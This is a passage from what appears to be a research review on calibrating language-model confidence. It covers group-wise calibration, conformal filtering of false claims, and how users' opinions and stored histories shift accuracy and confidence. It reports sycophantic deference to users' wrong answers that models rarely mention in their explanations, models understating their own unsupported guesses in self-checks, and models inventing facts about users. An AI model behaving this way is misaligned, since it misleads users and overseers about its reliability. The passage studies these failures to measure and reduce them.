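Here $S_{p,g}$ is the set of answers in that group at that level, $P(S_{p,g})$ is its share of all the labelled answers, and $\Delta_{p,g}$ is the fraction of answers in the set that are right, minus $p$. The loop adds $\Delta_{p,g}$ to the confidence of every answer in the set, rounds the confidences again and repeats the search.

The loop tends to correct large groups first, because a group's value is its share of all answers multiplied by the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose 10% of all answers are about mathematics and have 80% confidence, but only 70% of them are right. Their value is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. If 1% of all answers are about religion and have 80% confidence, but only 50% of them are right, their value is 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009. The loop corrects mathematics first, although the gap for religion is three times as large.

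The loop stops when each group's average squared gap, multiplied by the group's share of answers, is below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, a group with a 10% share can still have a typical gap of 10 percentage points, and a group with a 1% share can have a typical gap of about 32 points. Multicalibration in this form therefore gives a weaker guarantee for small groups.

The simple loop also overfits, because some combinations of group and level contain very few labelled answers. To reduce this, Detommaso and colleagues changed the loop so that it corrects the confidence scores of all answers above or below a level together, rescales them with a formula like Platt scaling instead of adding a constant, and ends when the Brier score on separate data stops falling.

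The tests used four small models and six sets of questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the average Brier score was 0.305 before correction. The simple loop lowered it to 0.252, but a single rescaling formula for all questions did better, at 0.228. The improved loop reached 0.225.

Most of the gain by topic also came from ordinary rescaling. Before correction, the largest average squared gap among 16 MMLU topics was 0.178, for ethics. After rescaling with one formula, the largest was 0.068, for religion, and the improved loop lowered this only to 0.064, which is still a typical gap of about 25 points. The improved loop had the smallest error of all the methods in 10 of the 16 topics, but the differences were often tiny.

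Groups mattered much more for biographies. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in the answers to real Google searches or in the related Wikipedia articles. They grouped the biographies by attributes of their subjects: region, sex or gender, whether the person plays professional sport, whether they have an entry in the film database IMDb, and how much information the public database Wikidata holds about them. Single attributes and pairs gave 77 overlapping groups.

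They compared ordinary Platt scaling with a version that adds an adjustment for each group:

$$c' = \sigma\Bigl(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 c + \sum_{g} \lambda_g\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the claim belongs to } g\}\Bigr)$$

For Llama 2, with confidence estimated from repeated sampling, ordinary scaling left an average squared error of 0.00022 over all claims, a typical gap of about 1.5 points. In the worst group, the squared error was 0.058, a typical gap of 24 points. Adding the group adjustments reduced the worst group's gap to about 8 points and slightly reduced the overall error.

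Calibration was worst for people from Europe or the Middle East with few entries in Wikidata. The five groups that gained most from the adjustments all consisted of people with few entries, whichever model wrote the biographies. The amount of public information about a person therefore seems to matter more than nationality or gender alone.

The formula guarantees only multiaccuracy, not multicalibration, but it had a lower worst-group error than the simple correction loop for both models and all three kinds of confidence that Liu and Wu tried. Group adjustments can help only where groups still differ after ordinary rescaling, which may be why they helped more with these biographies than with the MMLU topics.

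### Varying the threshold or the level

Group adjustments also work for thresholds used to delete claims. Liu and Wu started with a single threshold, found the group whose coverage was furthest from the target (allowing for its size), gave it a new threshold and repeated the process. They also tried a regression that predicts a threshold from an answer's claim scores, with and without group terms.

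Coverage improved less than calibration did. With a 90% target, the regression's coverage for people with few Wikidata entries was off by 5.6 points for Llama 2, and adding group terms reduced this error to 1.7 points. Repeatedly changing the threshold cut the average error from 3.3 points to 1.8 in the five groups that improved most, but raised it from 2.3 to 2.9 in the five that fared worst. On average, the group methods kept about as many claims per biography as the ordinary ones.

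Cherian and colleagues tried to improve coverage within groups and keep more of each answer. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer medical questions from four existing collections, and counted a claim as false if a reference answer did not support it. They used the conditional conformal method described earlier to set a threshold that varies with features of the question and answer.

The first change was to combine four claim scores, using learned weights that kept the most claims while still meeting the coverage conditions. With the level fixed at 90%, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24%, for the frequency score alone, to 39%, but the filter still deleted most of the text.

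They then let the level vary between questions. The system estimates which level would keep at least 70% of an answer's claims and reports that level with the filtered answer. For "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", filtering at 90% removed nearly the whole answer, while filtering at 63% kept almost all of it, including the advice on age and the timing of the two doses. The two versions also used different claim scores, so the change of level does not fully explain the difference.

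A level of 63% leaves up to a 37% chance that at least one remaining claim is unsupported. The reader gets a fuller answer but has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. In the tests, the levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims.

Cherian and colleagues also generated 8,516 biographies and grouped them by how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. A single threshold gave uneven coverage across these groups. Their method kept coverage close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. The test allowed up to three false claims per biography, because a guarantee of no false claims would rarely have had a stated probability above 50%.

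### Methods from 2026

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier filters delete too much because the threshold for each past answer depends on its single highest-scoring false claim. In the paper's method, MACI, three language models each give a probability that a claim is true, and MACI takes a weighted average. It then keeps claims in order from most to least probable, as long as the product of the kept claims' probabilities stays above a threshold.

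For example, suppose four claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70. Their running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. If the estimates were perfect and the claims independent, the product would be the chance that all the kept claims are true. Neither condition holds exactly, so MACI sets the threshold from past answers, separately for each group.

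Noh and colleagues compared MACI with a single threshold and with Cherian and colleagues' method at a fixed level. They used the same medical questions and ExpertQA, a set of questions from several professional fields. The table gives the results for a target of 90%, including the lowest coverage among six overlapping groups in each set. Three of the groups are levels of risk that an answer contains false claims. The other three are kinds of question in the medical set and fields in ExpertQA.

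| Method | Medical: lowest group coverage | Medical: claims kept | ExpertQA: lowest group coverage | ExpertQA: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 88% | 2% | 87% | 13% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 86% | 31% | 84% | 17% |
| MACI | 89% | 50% | 89% | 15% |

MACI came closest to the target in the worst group on both datasets, and it kept by far the most text on medical questions. On ExpertQA, Cherian and colleagues' method kept slightly more text than MACI, but its overall coverage was only 85%.

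Part of MACI's advantage probably comes from better claim scores. It uses estimates from three large models, while the method from Cherian and colleagues relies on repeated samples in this comparison. In tests by Cherian and colleagues, a better combination of scores alone raised the share of medical claims kept from 24% to 39%. Percentages of claims kept are therefore comparable only within a paper.

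Answers with equal coverage can still differ in usefulness. For medical questions with a high risk of false claims, MACI kept 41% of the claims, compared with 50% overall. Someone who asks about a subject the model handles poorly gets an answer that is just as likely to be free of errors but contains less.

Noh and colleagues consider varying error levels unsuitable for medicine and law, where they want a fixed error rate. On biographies, they set Cherian and colleagues' varying-level method to keep about as much text as MACI. The varying-level method kept 26% of the claims, and 72% of its filtered answers had no false claims. MACI kept 28% of the claims, and 90% of its filtered answers had no false claims.

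MACI's guarantee still depends on new questions resembling those used to calibrate it. When Noh and colleagues calibrated it on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones, coverage in the three risk groups fell to between 82% and 88%. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones raised coverage to between 89% and 94%, but in the medium-risk group the share of claims kept fell from 55% to 27%.

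A developer may not know in advance which groups matter. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt, so the developer doesn't have to choose groups. A small neural network uses a numerical representation of the prompt to predict how much uncertainty the system can allow before a false claim gets through. The system divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction and applies one threshold to the results.

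Suppose the network predicts 0.8 for a question about an invention and 0.4 for one about a landmark, and the threshold is 1. A claim with an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63 in the answer about the invention, so the system keeps it. In the answer about the landmark, it scores 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so the system deletes it.

The tests used answers in eight categories, including cities, films and historical events. One experiment with Mistral 7B calibrated answers about inventions and landmarks together. An ordinary threshold gave the right coverage on average, but it deleted too much from answers about inventions and too little from answers about landmarks. The adjusted threshold came close to the target for both. However, the guarantee still holds only on average, so it offers no protection for a category where the network is inaccurate.

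The underlying scores also limit how much text any filter can keep. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared six ways to score claims using PR-AUC, which measures how well a score picks out false claims and is 1 for a perfect score. For Mistral 7B, the best method got 0.36 and random scores got 0.19. With scores this weak, a filter has to delete many true claims to catch the false ones.

Conditional Factuality Control (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) produces a set of sampled answers instead of one shortened answer. Its results therefore cannot be compared with those of methods that shorten an answer on the share of claims kept.

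### The labelled data these methods need

A conformal filter needs many more marked claims than past answers, because each answer provides only one threshold, however many claims it contains. A method that calibrates individual claims can use every marked claim, although claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

Liu and Wu repeated their tests with a smaller set of 683 people, which left 546 for calibration instead of about 6,800. The group methods for deleting claims no longer gave more even coverage than the ordinary ones. Group adjustments to confidence still helped, because 683 biographies contain more than 17,000 claims. For Llama 2, these adjustments reduced the typical gap in the worst group from about 22 points to 19, a much smaller gain than with the full set.

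The other filters also used large sets. Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 medical answers to learn the scores and levels and another 2,354 to calibrate the thresholds. For biographies they calibrated on 5,890 answers, but only about 88 of these (1.5%) were about people in the group with the fewest page views. Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 answers in each category, three times as many as the earlier study whose design they followed, and used 120 of them for calibration and 90 to train the network. Their network can learn from all eight categories at once, while MACI needs a separate set for every group. MACI's guarantee still holds for a small group, but its threshold is stricter and deletes more text.

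Marking the 206,620 claims in Llama 2's 8,541 biographies by hand would take one person more than 3,400 hours, at a minute per claim. Liu and Wu, Cherian and colleagues, and Rubashevskii and colleagues all used language models to do the marking instead.

A filter calibrated this way guarantees how often the automatic marker would accept the remaining claims, not how often they are true. In one of Liu and Wu's examples, the ordinary methods deleted every claim about the Greek philosopher Anaximander, while the group methods kept five. The marker accepted all five, including the claim that his work "has survived to the present day", though only a fragment has. If the marker makes more mistakes about little-known people, the corrected confidence for claims about them will also be wrong, and the test results will not show it.

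### Who belongs to the groups

Nearly all the groups in these tests are topics, kinds of question or attributes of the person an answer describes. The rest are based on the source of a question or the risk of false claims. If a woman asks for a biography of a male footballer, Liu and Wu's method counts the answer in the groups for men and for professional sport, and nothing about her affects the confidence.

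None of the five papers tests calibration for different groups of users. Detommaso and colleagues mention that groups could be based on information about the user, and Noh and colleagues list user populations among the distinctions a guarantee might cover, but neither team tested this. The biography tests could not have found differences between users because every request had the same wording apart from the subject's name.

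The same algorithms would work for groups of users if a developer had enough marked answers and knew which group each user belonged to. Correcting by topic may already help if users differ mainly in what they ask about. In the earlier example, the model was right 85% of the time for group A and 60% for group B. If the gap arises because B asks more questions about obscure people, calibrating by topic would lower confidence on those questions and suit both groups. If the model does worse for B on the same topics, perhaps because its users write in a second language or leave out details, correcting by topic would still leave the model's confidence too high for B.

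The choice of models also limits these tests. The 2024 tests used models now long out of date. MACI filtered existing answers, mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Rubashevskii and colleagues used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A leading model from 2026 probably makes fewer false claims, so a filter could keep more of its text. But these tests cannot show whether its remaining errors are spread more evenly between groups.

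## Experiments on how a user's opinions and history change a model's confidence

A model's answer to a factual question and its confidence in that answer can change when the user suggests an answer or the prompt includes notes from past conversations, even though the right answer is the same for everyone. The best-studied cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Researchers have measured its effect on answers far more often than its effect on confidence.

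### Suggested answers

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) describe *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* as the first study of sycophancy and uncertainty together. They used 3,900 difficult reasoning and exam questions, each with one right answer, and 800 unfinished conversations whose outcome the model had to predict, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal.

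The models answered each question without a suggestion, with a simulated user suggesting the right answer, and with the user suggesting a random wrong one. The researchers could then mix the results to represent users who are right 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of the time. The user either said "I am about 20% sure I am correct", said the same with 80%, or gave no confidence level.

The table shows how accuracy on the factual questions changed when the user gave a suggestion without a confidence level.

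| Model | All suggestions wrong | All suggestions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −16 points | +20 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −7 points | +30 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −20 points | +30 points |

Wrong suggestions hurt the conversation forecasts more, lowering four models' scores by 21 to 45 points. Sicilia and colleagues suspect this is because the outcomes themselves were uncertain.

How sure the user claimed to be had little effect on the models' answers. On the factual questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 9 to 20 points when the user claimed to be 80% sure, and by 7 to 17 points when the user claimed to be 20% sure. Only 1.5% of the explanations that the researchers examined mentioned the suggestion, so the user would rarely have known about its influence.

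Wrong suggestions seemed to harm the models' confidence estimates less than their accuracy. The researchers used Platt scaling to turn the models' token probabilities into confidence. On the factual questions, the Brier score barely changed when every suggestion was wrong and improved by 0.10 when every suggestion was right.

Much of that improvement probably came from the higher accuracy. Always stating the average accuracy gives a Brier score of 0.21 at 70% accuracy, for example, but 0.09 at 90%. Sicilia and colleagues therefore also report the Brier skill score, which allows for this:

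$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the confidence}}{\text{Brier score of always stating the average accuracy}}$$

On this measure, a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy scores 0% and perfect confidence scores 100%. Ordinary Platt scaling scored between 2% and 6.5%, only slightly better than the constant. The researchers refitted the formula for each share of correct suggestions, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work if fitted only to questions without suggestions, as it would be by a developer using a standard benchmark.

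### Adding the user's behaviour to the estimate

SyRoUP, the method that Sicilia and colleagues propose, gives Platt scaling a separate adjustment for each kind of user behaviour:

$$\text{logit}(c') = (a + a_u) + (b + b_u)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the model's raw score, $c'$ is the corrected confidence, and $u$ is one of four cases: no suggestion, a suggestion without a confidence level, a suggestion with 20% confidence, or a suggestion with 80% confidence. The developer fits all the values to marked answers.

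In the earlier example, Platt scaling lowered a raw confidence of 95% to 73%. Suppose that is the correction when the user suggests nothing, and that the fitted value of $a_u$ is −1 after a hesitant (20%) suggestion and +1 after a confident (80%) one, with $b_u$ at zero. The same 95% would then become 49% after the hesitant suggestion and 88% after the confident one.

SyRoUP helped most when suggestions were reliable. On a mixture of factual questions with and without suggestions, it raised the skill score from 2% to 13% when every suggestion was right, but only from 6.5% to 7.3% when every suggestion was wrong. For the conversation forecasts, the researchers simulated some calibrated users, who were right 20% of the time when they claimed 20% confidence and 80% of the time when they claimed 80%. SyRoUP raised the skill score for token probabilities from −0.6% to 5.0% with these users, but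 made almost no difference with users who were right half the time whatever confidence they claimed.

A developer would therefore need to know how reliable the users' confidence is, and that varies from person to person. The formula also ignores whether the model's answer matches the user's suggestion. If a user is 20% sure, the formula applies the same correction whether the model agrees or disagrees with them, although the two cases probably call for different corrections.

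### When a change in confidence is justified

A user's opinion can be evidence about the correct answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the first a 60% probability. The user then says the second is correct. If this user is right 80% of the time on such questions, and the opinion is independent of what the model already knows, the odds on the first answer should fall from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.375. This is a probability of 27%. If the user is right only half the time, the model should stay at 60%. The prompt could be identical in both cases, so a drop to 27% does not by itself show sycophancy.

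Accuracy tests like those above show when deference does harm, but not whether it was reasonable given what the model knew. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate harmful deference from unreasonable deference by adding a third party. The model first gives a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then another after reading that a named stranger believes something, and a third after reading that the user believes it. If the model treats opinions only as evidence and has no reason to trust the user more than the stranger, the last two probabilities should be the same.

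A user's opinion and a stranger's opinion had different effects on all six models in the main comparison. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stranger's opinion would move a probability of 50% to about 52%, and the user's would move it to about 54%. With Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, a stranger's opinion had almost no effect, but the user's would move 50% to about 76%. With GPT-4o mini, most of the change also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's, so a test without this control would have greatly overstated the model's sycophancy.

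The control is not perfect, because users often do know more than a stranger about their own circumstances. Atwell and colleagues therefore also check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 40% chance, and says that a certain piece of evidence would appear 60% of the time if the outcome were going to happen and 20% of the time if not. By Bayes' rule, its probability after seeing the evidence should be

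$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 67\%$$

Suppose the correct probability is 67%. A user's opinion that pushes the model's estimate from 75% to 85% increases the error, while one that pushes it from 60% to 67% removes the error, though for a bad reason. In the results, sycophancy usually increased the error when a model had already moved its estimate too far and reduced it when the model had moved too little. A test that measures only the average error could therefore miss sycophancy altogether.

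Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, remove the evidence instead. They add an opinion such as "It is certainly the case" to a question, then replace it with its opposite and leave everything else unchanged. The score compares how often the model gives a chosen answer under each opinion:

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{opinion for it})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{opinion against it})}$$

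If a model says "yes" to 60% of the questions after the user gives an opinion in favour and 30% after an opinion against, the score is log₁₀(60/30), or 0.30. On moral disputes from Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Scores tended to rise as users worded their opinions with more certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on debate questions, where it often moved away from opinions that users expressed with certainty.

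Telling a model not to be sycophantic did not reliably help, and it made Llama 4 Scout worse. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked much better. This brought most models' scores close to zero, though Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37 on the most certain opinions, and Haiku moved even further from the user's opinion.

A model could also score zero by ignoring everything the user says. Bhalla and Gligorić tested for this by adding real arguments for and against the claim to 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet still responded to the arguments while using the remedy. This is the right kind of check, but it covers only one model, which also wrote the arguments.

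*BASIL* and *SWAY* both use forecasts, moral judgements or matters of opinion, so their figures may not apply to factual questions. The same designs would work for factual questions, and researchers could also measure calibration because the answers are known.

In longer conversations, a model's confidence may also change because its own earlier answers remain in the prompt. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate this effect from deference to the user. The method uses follow-up questions that request more detail without expressing agreement or disagreement, so any change in confidence can't be a response to the user's opinion.

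### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how strongly a model's ordinary wording supports a claim, because few users ask for a percentage. The researchers used language models to generate 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, written as if by doubtful, neutral and convinced users. Other language models then read each prompt and each reply, and estimated how likely its author seemed to think the claim was. The researchers chose claims on which a user was unlikely to have information that the model lacked, and dropped prompts that contained new evidence.

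For each claim, they fitted a line between the user's apparent belief $v$ and the model's expressed belief $c$:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(v)$$

The Pander Score is the average $\beta$ times 100. The table gives the scores for six leading models from August 2026, in conversation and when the user asked for a piece of work.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
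| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

A model that would express 50% belief to a neutral user would, to a user who seems 90% sure, express 54% with a score of 7, 65% with a score of 28 and 82% with a score of 70. Some current models therefore move little toward the user's view in conversation, but all 18 models in the study moved further when carrying out instructions. In one such instruction, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms clearly show no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. The scores for instructions include only prompts where the judges were confident that the truth mattered, which excludes requests such as talking points for a debate.

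The ranking is more dependable than the exact scores. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash. The scores also don't measure calibration, since a model that is always wrong and never changes its responses would score zero.

Sycophancy may not show up in an overall calibration figure. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a model to be sycophantic raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.006, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

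### Stored histories

An assistant's memory of a user can mislead the model even when the user offers no opinion. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that irrelevant memories often interfere with the model's understanding of what the user wants. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied factual errors and built a test called PFQABench.

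PFQABench has 500 users with long chat histories from an existing dataset. Each user has one personal question, which requires the history, and one factual question, which does not. To choose the factual question, the researchers searched two large sets of questions for those closest in meaning to each of the user's past conversations. They ranked the matches by frequency and closeness, and drew one from the top 100. These factual questions are therefore much more likely than usual to be confused with something in the user's history.

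The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four ways of adding the user's history, such as retrieving relevant chats or summarising the user in a profile. Factual accuracy ranged from 9% to 40% across the twelve combinations of model and method. With retrieval, accuracy fell as they included more of the history.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The questions were deliberately confusing, and the prompts told the models to answer from the chat history or the summary, neither of which contained the answer. The main comparison also lacks results for the same questions without history, so it does not show how many of the errors the history caused.

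The remedy, FPPS, changes the model's activations while it answers:

1. The developer finds the layer of the model where adding the history most changes the probability of the right answer.
2. A small classifier reads the activations at that layer and estimates the risk that the history is distorting a factual answer.
3. If the risk is above a threshold, the "hard" version removes the history's effect by restoring the activations the model would have had without it. The "soft" version never does this, but pushes the activations towards a pattern typical of correct factual answers when the risk is high, or of correct personal answers when it is low. The "mixed" version uses the hard method above the threshold and the soft method below it.

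| Version | Accuracy on factual questions | Change in accuracy on personal questions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9–40% | None |
| Soft | 18–44% | −1 to +1 points |
| Hard | 58–86% | −10 to −1 points |
| Mixed | 58–85% | −4 to 0 points |

The mixed version recovers nearly as many factual answers as the hard one and reduces personalisation much less. A loss of 4 points still matters because the models answered at most half of the personal questions correctly to begin with.

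The classifier may not work as well in a real assistant. It was trained on factual questions whose answers the history had made worse and personal questions whose answers the history had improved, and these came from different datasets. It may have learned mainly to tell the two kinds of question apart. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit by identifying factual questions and leaving the history out of the prompt. This simpler method would also work for commercial models, whose activations outside developers can't change. But neither approach would easily handle a question that needs both factual knowledge and the user's history, such as whether a drug is safe with the medicines a user mentioned last month.

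Sun and colleagues also simulated learning, with small models as students and larger ones as teachers. Students' accuracy was about 10 points lower after lessons from a teacher with access to a chat history than after lessons from one without. But the researchers prompted the first teacher to answer concisely and the second to explain step by step for a beginner, which could account for some of the difference.

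None of these experiments measured confidence. If a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, the user at least gets a warning. But if a history cuts the model's accuracy from 80% to 30% and its stated confidence stays at 80%, the calibration error rises from zero to 50 points.

### Education, country and language

A model may also treat people differently because of who they say they are. In 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported that leading models were less reliable when the prompt described a user with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. Those models are now out of date, and there is much less evidence on how current models respond to users' attributes than on how they respond to users' opinions.

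A user's stated expertise seems to matter little for sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by at most 4.4% for any model. An expert's opinion should usually count for more than a beginner's, so the models weighed this evidence poorly, but beginners did not fare noticeably worse than experts.

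Language may matter more. Botas and colleagues tested only English, but they cite 2026 work to suggest that sycophancy may be greater in other languages, especially those with little training text. Sun and colleagues cite 2025 research in which personalisation changed the balance between safety and usefulness for different demographic groups, but neither this result nor the one on sycophancy is about calibration.

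A good test would be to ask a model the same factual questions, changing only the description of the user, and compare accuracy, refusals and calibration separately. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model whose confidence matches its accuracy, at 85% for graduates and 60% for people who left school early, is still giving the second group worse answers to the same questions.

### Calibration figures measured without user context

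Most published calibration figures come from prompts that contain no opinion, history or description of the user. They are a reasonable guide to the first neutral question in a new chat with memory switched off. Once an assistant adds personal context, the test questions no longer resemble the ones it has to answer. Conformal guarantees also no longer apply, because the calibration questions and the personalised ones are not exchangeable.

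Even then, the average may look fine because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for groups A and B. If half the suggestions given to Llama 3.1 8B were right, its overall accuracy on the factual questions would rise by only about 2 points. A model whose confidence did not change with the suggestions would still look well calibrated overall, but it would be about 16 points too confident with users who were wrong, who most need a warning, and about 20 points too cautious with users who were right.

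A context-free figure is more useful for a model that resists users' opinions. It is probably a better guide to conversations with Claude Fable 5 than with GLM-5.2, though less so when either model is carrying out instructions. Even for a resistant model, it doesn't show how a stored history affects the model's confidence.

Developers could measure the missing part with fairly little work. The right answer to a factual question doesn't depend on the user, so they can reuse the same questions and reference answers, add a right suggestion, a wrong suggestion or a typical user history, and report the calibration error for each. They would still have to mark the new replies. The result with a typical history is the most relevant for an assistant with memory, because people will use it with a history.

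## Experiments on confidence in claims about the user

An assistant with memory also makes claims about its user, such as where they live, what they like or how they would answer a question. User history can distort a model's answers about general facts, but the simpler problem with claims about the user is that the history may not contain the answer. Researchers have tested whether models recognise such gaps, whether their certainty about a person's preferences matches that person's choices, and whether asking questions reduces the uncertainty.

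### Invented facts about the user

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures how often twelve models make claims about a user that the evidence does not support. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 fictional people, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three facts about each person. For example, it sees that one man works as a software engineer at a Seattle start-up, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee.

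The model then carries out six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's home. Claude Opus 4.7, which is not one of the twelve models, splits each response into claims about the user and gives every claim one of four labels:

- Grounded: the claim restates a revealed fact, such as that the engineer enjoys climbing.
- Reasonable: the claim is one common-sense step from the facts, such as that someone watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
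- Stereotype: the claim relies on a group the person belongs to, such as that a software engineer's home has a modern, functional design.
- Fabricated: nothing supports the claim, such as that the engineer wants to meet someone who shares his passion for adventure.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims labelled stereotype or fabricated. It ranged from 35% to 49% across models, and only 24% to 31% of claims were grounded. The rate varied widely by task, from 27% for the birthday gift to 48% for the letter and 58% for the home.

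Some of these tasks call for invention. A user who asks what the assistant thinks their home looks like expects a guess and can immediately tell if it is wrong. Invention in the letter is more worrying, because the employer who reads it cannot tell that the model made up the applicant's leadership skills.

The over-inference rate measures how often models go beyond the three revealed facts, not how often they are wrong. The labels depend only on those facts, so a correct guess still counts as over-inference. An assistant's confidence should likewise reflect the information it has.

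### Why the models' own checks mislead

After each task, the model labelled the claims in its own response. The table compares the over-inference rate from these labels with the rate from the judge. The last column shows how well the model's own rate identifies responses where the judge found more over-inference than in that model's median response.

| Model | Rate according to the judge | Rate according to the model | AUROC |
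|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 13.0% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.4% | 40.8% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 20.1% | 0.65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 58.2% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 46.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 41.6% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 43.2% | 0.74 |

Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference but had the most, so choosing a model by its self-reported rate would select the worst one. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label their guesses. Qwen3-8B calls most of its guesses reasonable, while Kimi K2.5 is quick to call its own unsupported. The average over-inference rate across all twelve models is 40% by the models' own labels and 42% by the judge's, but these averages are close only because the strict and lenient models cancel out.

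The rank correlation between self-reported and actual over-inference rates is −0.60, so models with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher actual rates. This is weak evidence of a general rule, since the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, a small model and an old one, the correlation is only −0.33. A safer conclusion is that self-reported rates don't help in comparing models.

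The self-check is more useful within a single model. Its AUROC was at least 0.74 for nine of the twelve models, so a developer could fit a threshold to their model and use the check to decide which responses to review.

Models also make far fewer unsupported claims when asked only to list what they can infer from the three facts. In that task, the judge faulted 0.7% to 4.6% of their inferences. The models can often separate evidence from guesswork, but they do not do so when writing a letter or a dating profile.

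Unsupported guesses can also build up in an assistant's memory. In a small pilot with two fictional people, the models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125, and the model removed only 0.4% of them per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable, but the researchers found no case where a contradiction led a model to withdraw an inference. They recommend labelling each stored attribute as stated by the user, inferred from evidence, or produced by the model without evidence.

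### Fine-tuning and retrieval as memory

How an assistant stores a user's history affects whether it recognises that the history doesn't cover a question. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, compared two methods using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One fine-tunes a small set of extra weights on each user's history. The other leaves the model unchanged and retrieves the five passages of the history closest to the question. It tells the model to reply that the topic has not come up if those passages are irrelevant.

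Claude wrote histories for 50 fictional people and twelve questions about each. Half the questions were about facts in the history, such as which city the person lives in. The other half were about facts missing from the history, such as whether the person had mentioned a peanut allergy, and the right response was that the subject had not come up.

| Memory | Right when the fact was present | Right when the fact was absent |
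|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, told to abstain | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuning, told to abstain | 70.7% | 53.3% |

Retrieval scored 90 points higher than fine-tuning on absent facts, but only retrieval had the instruction to abstain. When both methods had the instruction, the gap was 46 points. Fine-tuning still recalled twice as many of the facts that were present as retrieval did.

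Retrieval's 99% accuracy on absent facts also makes its denials look more reliable than they are. Suppose half of a user's questions are about facts in the history and half are about facts absent from it, and the model says "we have not discussed that" whenever it finds no match. It would say this for 99.0% of the absent facts and 64.7% of the present ones, so it would be right only 99.0/(99.0 + 64.7), or 60%, of the times it said so. Which method is better depends on whether forgetting a fact or inventing one does more harm.

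Recalling facts and inventing them seem to depend partly on the same weights. When Deng set some of the fine-tuned weights to zero, accuracy on absent facts rose from 40% to 73%, but accuracy on present facts fell from 42% to 22%. The starting values in this experiment are far from the 8.7% and 73.7% in the main comparison, so the exact size of the gap between the methods is uncertain.

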